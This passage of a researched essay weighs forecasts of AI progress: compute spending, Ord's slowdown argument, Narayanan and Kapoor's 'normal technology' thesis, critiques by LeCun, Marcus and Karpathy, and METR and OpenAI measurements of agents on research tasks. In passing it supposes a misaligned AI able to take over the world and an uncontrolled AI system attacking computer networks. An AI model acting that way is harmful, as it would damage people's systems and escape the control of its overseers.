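A shared mood can explain why a belief spreads without showing that the belief is false. METR's investigators used test scores and training data as well as interviews, and Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Lambert's explanation therefore accounts for the staff's high estimates of their own productivity better than for METR's finding.

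### Chips, power and money

AI's recent gains have depended partly on spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and abilities, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. If Anthropic's kept quadrupling, the company would be spending about $640 billion a year by late 2028 and more than $10 trillion a year by late 2030, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces.

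Physical supply could slow growth before investors do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis names three bottlenecks: logic chips, which do the calculations, memory chips, which hold the model and its working data, and electrical power. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents or tasks. The best models would then cost more, though smaller, more efficient models would soon match what today's best models can do.

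Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. That is far more than the number of human AI researchers, so a memory shortage alone would not prevent automated research. But the same chips also have to serve paying customers, and automated researchers need compute for experiments. Lambert doubts that companies can keep giving research a constant share of their growing compute, particularly while they prepare to go public.

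AI progress could still be rapid if spending grew more slowly. Genewein and colleagues' growth factors imply that effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year even if spending stopped growing, compared with about 11-fold now. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong, uses similar numbers to estimate a tenfold increase every 1.6 years.

Those calculations treat algorithmic progress as independent of compute, but some ideas help only very large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this makes a software-only intelligence explosion less likely but guesses that the effect is small.

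Some of METR's critics think spending explains much of Anthropic's progress. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that sceptics pointed to the company's compute spending, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has become more expensive, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But compute could still explain much of the earlier, slower progress, so a spending slowdown could slow progress even if METR is right about the acceleration.

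### Ord's reasons to expect slowing from 2027

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. He counts AI as transformative if it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He sees about a one-in-five chance of that within five years. His case for a slowdown concerns the three ways developers turn compute into ability: larger initial training runs, more reinforcement learning, and more inference.

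In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Inference means running a finished model, and more of it lets the model reason for longer. Ord compared the two using a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

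Companies could afford such poor returns because they had been using very little compute for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had increased that compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training run, a further tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. He calculated that another millionfold increase would take five years' worth of the world's electricity.

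That leaves inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its presumed predecessor by 34 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems. Only 6 of those points came from better answers at the same length, and the other 28 from reasoning up to 30 times as long. He separately estimated that OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer, on tasks that take people an hour and a half and that o3 fails half the time. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

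In February 2026 Ord concluded that compute scaling would become perhaps half as important to AI progress, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though he did not rule out a new method that would restore the old pace. He had expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, but METR's estimate suggests the opposite, at least for Anthropic. His main prediction, for 2027 onward, has not yet been tested.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that new abilities are often expensive at first, but argues that their cost soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and the cost had fallen roughly threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed ability falls five- to tenfold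 a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones often do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks.

Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the chart Ord used, and better training methods have probably improved the returns since then. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models now use more compute partly because they complete larger tasks, just as a person would need more hours for a larger task. Together, these replies weaken Ord's case that high prices will keep AI out of ordinary use for long. They give less support to the claim that the best models will keep improving at the same rate, because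 falling prices help most with abilities that AI already has.

### Events that would tell the two views apart

Lambert gives no dates, but he largely agrees with Richard Ngo, a researcher who expects no superintelligence for at least eight years. Ngo thinks progress will be so fast that people who predicted an early explosion will seem to have been right. Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, yet he also expects very rapid progress. Impressive new models or proofs of famous theorems would therefore be consistent with either an explosion or fast progress without one. So would large changes to office work, since Lambert thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers without an explosion.

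The forecasts differ more clearly on these points.

| Test | If an explosion is near | If progress stays fast but steady |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress in 2027 | Keeps rising as AI does more of the research | Levels off, or slows as growth in compute slows |
| AI abilities in 2027 | Superintelligence, in Kokotajlo's forecast | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at human speed, in Erdil's |
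| AI research in 2028 | Companies rely on AI alone to choose and run experiments | AI runs most experiments, but people still set the direction |
| End of 2030 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, as Patel expects | No superintelligence, as Ngo expects |

Erdil's predictions for 2027 come from his debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. His median date for full automation puts him close to the researchers who expect change to take decades. One uneventful year would not refute the early forecasts, because several of the forecasters put much of the probability after 2027.

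A second measurement of the pace of progress inside Anthropic, in late 2027, would be more informative than any single new product. If capabilities were still advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, AI would have given research a lasting boost without starting an intelligence explosion. If they were advancing four or five times as fast as in those years, without a matching jump in spending, that would be strong evidence against Lambert's argument.

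## The case for decades

Lambert expects fast progress without an explosion. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of progress matters less than most forecasters assume. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that transformative effects on the economy and society would take decades, because people and institutions change much more slowly than software. Other sceptics, including Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy, have argued that present methods lack abilities AI would need to replace people.

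Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they do not use the word to mean minor. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan placed AI "perhaps on the scale of electricity, the various industrial revolutions", which is roughly what other researchers mean by transformative AI. He disagrees with Patel and Kokotajlo mainly about pace and control. He still expects the change to take "decades, not months or years", and he expects people and organisations to keep control.

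### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor separate methods, applications and adoption, which people often group together as AI progress. Methods are underlying techniques, such as large language models. Applications are the products that firms build with these methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use.

In *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts that Narayanan later divided diffusion into two steps. First, early users work out what a product is good for and how to avoid its faults. Then whole industries, and sometimes laws, adapt to it. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. The early adopters are people who make simple apps for themselves, and the eventual adaptation is software tailored to each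 user.

Different things limit the speed of each stage. New methods depend on solving hard research problems, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) suggests that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. Products take time because customers expect software to behave predictably, and language models often don't. Users then have to change their habits. Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

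Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They report that most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques and none used transformers.

They give a sepsis detector as an example of what can go wrong with more complex models. Epic, a health-software company, built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which improved its test results but could not help predict the illness before a doctor suspected it. The example also counts slightly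 against the argument, since hospitals adopted the tool despite the fault.

Outside such fields, access to AI can be mistaken for use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Greater productivity also may not benefit society. For example, if the lawyers on both sides of a case can draft arguments faster, they may just draft more of them.

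### The electricity precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor draw heavily on the history of electricity. The economist Brad DeLong uses a study by Paul David to summarise that history in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. Inventors developed the dynamo in the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise to take full advantage of it. The large productivity gains came only in the 1920s.

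At first, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little. Later they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order the work was done instead of crowding them around a central source of power.

Steam took even longer. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its productivity gains came only after 1830. That was about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity surge came in the late 1990s.

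These precedents don't give a date for AI, because the date depends on the starting point. A 40-year delay would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but in 2052 if counted from the neural-network breakthroughs of 2012. AI also reaches offices through computers that people already have, so nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it. The precedents are more convincing as evidence that organisations take time to change. A very capable AI could plan a better hospital, but managers, staff and regulators would still have to accept the plan.

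Past technologies show how large the effects of a normal technology can be. The productivity economist Syverson (2026) notes that technologies of this kind have pushed labour productivity growth above 2.5% a year for a decade or longer. The 15% growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is far above those rates.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent because it treats human intelligence as a level fixed by biology that AI rises past. They argue that people owe their abilities more to their mastery of tools than to biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. They think it is more useful to ask how much power a system has to change its surroundings. Much of what limits that power lies outside the system, in laws and other people's decisions, so improving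 the system's design would not remove those limits.

This objection applies to the AI Futures Project's SAR milestone, which compares AI systems that do research with human researchers who have no AI. A company would compare those systems with researchers who also use AI. If people still improved the results, the company would keep them, and AI development would not yet be autonomous even though the AI had met the SAR definition.

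Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. Computers have a decisive advantage in chess because they calculate quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting has a simpler structure, so a good team can already get close to the smallest error that the available data allow.

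Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were comparing AI with trained people who use modern tools, not with the unaided human brain. That answers Alexander's point about evolution, but it does not show how many important tasks resemble chess. Patel's argument implies that AI research at least partly resembles chess, because a system that tests thousands of modest ideas benefits from extra computation.

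### Adoption inside an AI company

Most barriers to adoption are much weaker inside an AI company. The company can give its staff a new model before the public hears of it, and many of them are eager to use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly work at the company changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents much as people did at other technology firms. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms did not prevent these changes, though weak sales would eventually leave the company less money for chips.

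Narayanan and Kapoor mainly answer that faster research would not remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. Even if an AI company had an extraordinary model, a drug trial would still take years. They would therefore not have to dispute the doubling in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because they forecast AI's effects on society, while METR measured models' capabilities.

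Slow adoption is a better reason to expect delayed benefits than delayed harms. A new drug helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, but a stolen or uncontrolled AI system could attack a computer network without anyone choosing to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change also depends on their claim that controlling AI does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

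They also doubted that recursive self-improvement was near, writing in September 2025 that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it and that they had since found many more unsolved research problems than expected. That judgement looks less secure after Anthropic said in November 2026 that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Even so, according to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though METR thinks development could accelerate further by default.

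Narayanan adds in his slides that AI now has to "learn by doing", so slow adoption would also slow the invention of better methods. That is plausible for nursing or litigation, where AI developers depend on other organisations for practical experience, but less convincing for AI research, where they produce that experience themselves.

*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, runs to August 2026 and includes no reply to METR's estimate, but their 2025 guide suggests how they might respond. They wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they had never assumed that capabilities would stop improving. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By that standard, METR's estimate counts against their thesis to the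 extent that it makes recursive self-improvement seem more likely.

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel defended a similar view two weeks after METR's report. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he wrote that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". His claim is about adoption in ordinary life, so it could be true even if research inside AI companies were accelerating.

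### LeCun on language models

If AI companies can speed up their research without waiting for the rest of the economy, the claim that autonomous AI development is decades away needs another justification. One possibility is that current methods cannot produce a human-level researcher.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems built around a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions and could learn much of what it knows from video. He argues that people and animals learn how objects behave by watching and acting, and that text leaves out most of that knowledge.

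In 2023 LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If the model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token and can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens has a probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> of being correct. At an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none.

AI has since produced much longer correct work, including the 76,000-line computer-checked proof that Mowshowitz reported. The formula assumes that models cannot recover from mistakes, but newer models often correct their own, and tools such as Lean can catch others. These successes do not refute LeCun's claim about the physical world, since a system can prove theorems without understanding how objects move. But AI research takes place mostly on computers, so a model might automate much of it without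 that understanding.

LeCun has not always forecast a wait of several decades. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. He continues to back world models as an alternative to language models, and in late 2025 he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found a company that develops them.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that larger neural networks would remain unreliable and that researchers should combine them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Capabilities kept improving quickly over the next four years, contrary to the title. His concern about reliability has held up better. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague published research on the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably.

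Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He proposed five tests.

- Understand a film well enough to explain what is happening.
- Answer questions about a novel reliably.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

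Marcus would lose if AI passed at least three of the tests. Recent work in Lean suggests that the last test is within reach, though converting one famous proof does not show that AI can convert any proof it receives. The kitchen test requires a capable robot, so AI could automate a great deal of research and still fail it.

Marcus has argued that the success of models that use code interpreters supports his case for combining neural networks with symbolic systems. Models that use the proof assistant Lean could count as another example. But if such combinations work, they weaken the case that transformative AI is decades away, because companies can give their models these tools without first inventing a replacement for neural networks.

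### Karpathy on agents and learning

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents could not yet do the work of an employee, partly because they could not learn on the job. A new employee usually remembers a correction the next day, but a conversation doesn't change a language model's weights, so the correction is lost unless someone stores it and supplies it again.

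His years on self-driving cars had also made him cautious about impressive demonstrations. He said that raising a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as raising it from 90% to 99%. A prototype that usually works can therefore be years away from a product people can trust.

Karpathy soon changed his view of coding agents. In the October interview he said they had been little help with an unusual programming project, but by December they were writing most of his code. In 2026 he released his autoresearch tool. Turing Post reports that he later described AI companies as trying to remove researchers from running experiments as much as possible, while still letting people contribute ideas. This is a much larger role for agents than he had described a few months earlier, but having them run experiments does not solve the problem of learning on the job.

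Patel expects automated researchers to fix that problem within a few years, whereas Karpathy estimated in 2025 that fixing it and the other weaknesses he saw in agents would take about a decade.

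## Whether test scores show what AI can do in real research

Karpathy revised his opinion of coding agents once they were writing most of his code, but forecasters want evidence that other people can check. Many of them rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project called the trend in time horizons flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. By November, OpenAI and Google had published data on the tasks their staff give to AI. On one reading, AI could reliably finish only tasks of about 15 minutes or less.

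### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, gave the same tasks to AI models, and recorded how often each model succeeded. In a summary with the same title, METR (2025) reported that the time a task takes an expert strongly predicts whether a model can do it. Agents often have the skill for each step but fail to carry out many steps in sequence.

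METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

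A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.58. Because the curve is symmetrical, it also gives the model a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 52 hours, though METR had few tasks as long as even eight hours to test that.

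In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus objects to the 50% figure that most people quote, arguing that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. Even when a model has nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% success, he argues, it has plenty of room to improve at 80% and more at 95%. A 50% success rate may be enough where a computer can easily discard the failures, as it can with a formal proof, but not where a person has to find the mistakes.

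METR's tasks also differ from ordinary jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If these people's times were too long by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would not change. It would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

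The subject of the tasks also makes a large difference. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours required.

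### From four minutes to 16 hours

Most of the figures in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The later and intermediate figures come from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
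| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double depend on where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a modelling error, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had both used a doubling time of 5.5 months, switched to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

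These differences in doubling time become large within a year. Doubling every 196 days turns 16 hours into 58 after a year, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Doubling every four months gives 128 hours, a little over three weeks, and doubling every 89 days gives about 275 hours, or nearly seven weeks.

The recent values are also much less certain than the table suggests. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but the strongest models now pass most of the tasks in the set. The January set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR often guessed the human time for the longest tasks instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so in the two and a half months after Opus 4.5,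 the horizon could have barely grown or grown 13-fold.

METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a lower bound, so it cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026. Cotra still thought the direction was clear. In January she had forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

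In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from longer and more open-ended tasks, including work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially on the new tasks. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

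Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a researcher who can't do it would have trouble telling whether a new model was better than the last. The models' failure to design a useful evaluation is therefore more relevant to autonomous AI development than a few more hours added to their time horizon. But the failure doesn't show how close they came, because a design that needs one more revision and a worthless one would both count as not useful.

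### Two difficult tests solved in months

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. The model is put into small, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

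On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. This harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing long sessions. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair score for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score is still evidence of what a company can get out of its own model, since the company would use its own software. ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI.

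In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of the mathematics test mentioned earlier. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that September, 14 months after the first result, missing one problem. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are from different problem sets, but faulty problems could explain only a small part of the rise.

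In both tests, models handled problems that experts had written to be new and difficult, which counts against the idea that AI only repeats what it has seen. But how soon models do well on a test depends partly on which tasks its designers chose. METR wrote in a January note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years. Developers would learn nothing from a test on which every model scored zero for ten years, so few people write one. The tests that exist are therefore the ones models are most likely to do well on soon.

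Both tests also supply a problem and a quick score, and AI research often provides neither. In ARC-AGI-3, the model must discover its goal, but the designers have already set a definite one.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its own capabilities index. The index may still rank the models correctly, but it doesn't show what score a model needs to be good enough to replace a member of staff.

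### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on real research tasks. For *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier reviewed sessions in which OpenAI staff had used coding agents, to judge whether the agent had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It counted everyone in its research organisation as "researchers", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

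In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

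OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, has a longer series and a revised method. It reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rates varied widely with the kind of work. The table adds figures from the same report given by Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and by the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

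| Kind of task | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do best at monitoring, explaining and reporting, and worst at building systems that other people will depend on. This pattern is less favourable for full automation than the average suggests, because a company could hand nearly all its monitoring to agents and still need engineers for most of the code that runs its models.

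The sample has biases in both directions. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Success rates would rise without better models if researchers learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, but would understate the improvement if researchers delegated harder work as their trust grew. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the work that is hardest to judge, where critics expect AI to do worst.

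OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, those working on the first stage of training credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a small group, but the accounts that describe help from Codex all concern the newer model.

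### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares these data with the time horizons that forecasters use. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's data to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

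For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam used a rule of thumb: among models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The best scores have been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's estimate and by 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, which implies a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that METR warned it covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the gains.

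Applied to the benchmarks, the rule suggests that AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of almost nine hours at OpenAI and a little over six hours at Google. These horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its figures are based on a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher working on familiar code is such an expert. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long its own staff would take, a tenfold difference would leave only a three- or fourfold gap to explain. Another part may come from the rule of thumb, because it extends METR's results to models too strong for METR to measure well.

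Exponential growth would close a gap of this size quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32). At one doubling every four months, AI would reach today's benchmark level on real tasks in about 20 months, or around the middle of 2028. Closing Google's 41-fold gap would take about 21 months. Naam himself points out that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings.

Naam disputes that the real-task horizon doubles so fast. He finds that the horizon of OpenAI's models at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

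OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If its two groups of tasks took people three and six hours on average, a curve of the kind METR uses can be drawn through the two rates for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The October value at 80% is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The two doubling times differ so much because OpenAI's agents improved proportionally more on long tasks than the curve implies they did on short ones. Closing a 33-fold gap would take almost eight years at the slower rate, instead of 20 months, and about two years at the faster rate.

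However, the estimate of slower growth at 80% is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it uses two completion rates on long tasks to infer performance on tasks about ten times shorter. If agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. Naam had OpenAI's fuller chart, so his estimate of the level does not depend on this extrapolation. But five months of data, with a changing mix of tasks, are weak evidence for any claim about the long-run trend at 80%. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to such small changes, and its doubling time since March is only slightly longer than the four months that forecasters assume.

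The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate is for a 50% success rate, like METR's main figures, the gap with OpenAI's real tasks is about 13- to 17-fold, roughly half the gap Naam found at 80%.

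Naam credits *AI 2027* with expecting that benchmark times and real times might differ a lot. Its model also requires AI to handle tasks much longer than a working day. In April, Kokotajlo assumed that AI would need an 80% horizon of one year on METR's scale before it could replace all of a company's programmers, down from the three years he had assumed before. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Getting from there to a working year of 2,000 hours takes nine doublings, or three years at one doubling every four months, so his forecast of mid-2028 already relied on growth getting faster.

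Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that the well-defined coding tasks it does well are a small fraction of the IT industry. But he expects AI research to be an exception. OpenAI's data weaken the case for this, because AI had low success rates at building training environments and serving code, which are part of AI research.

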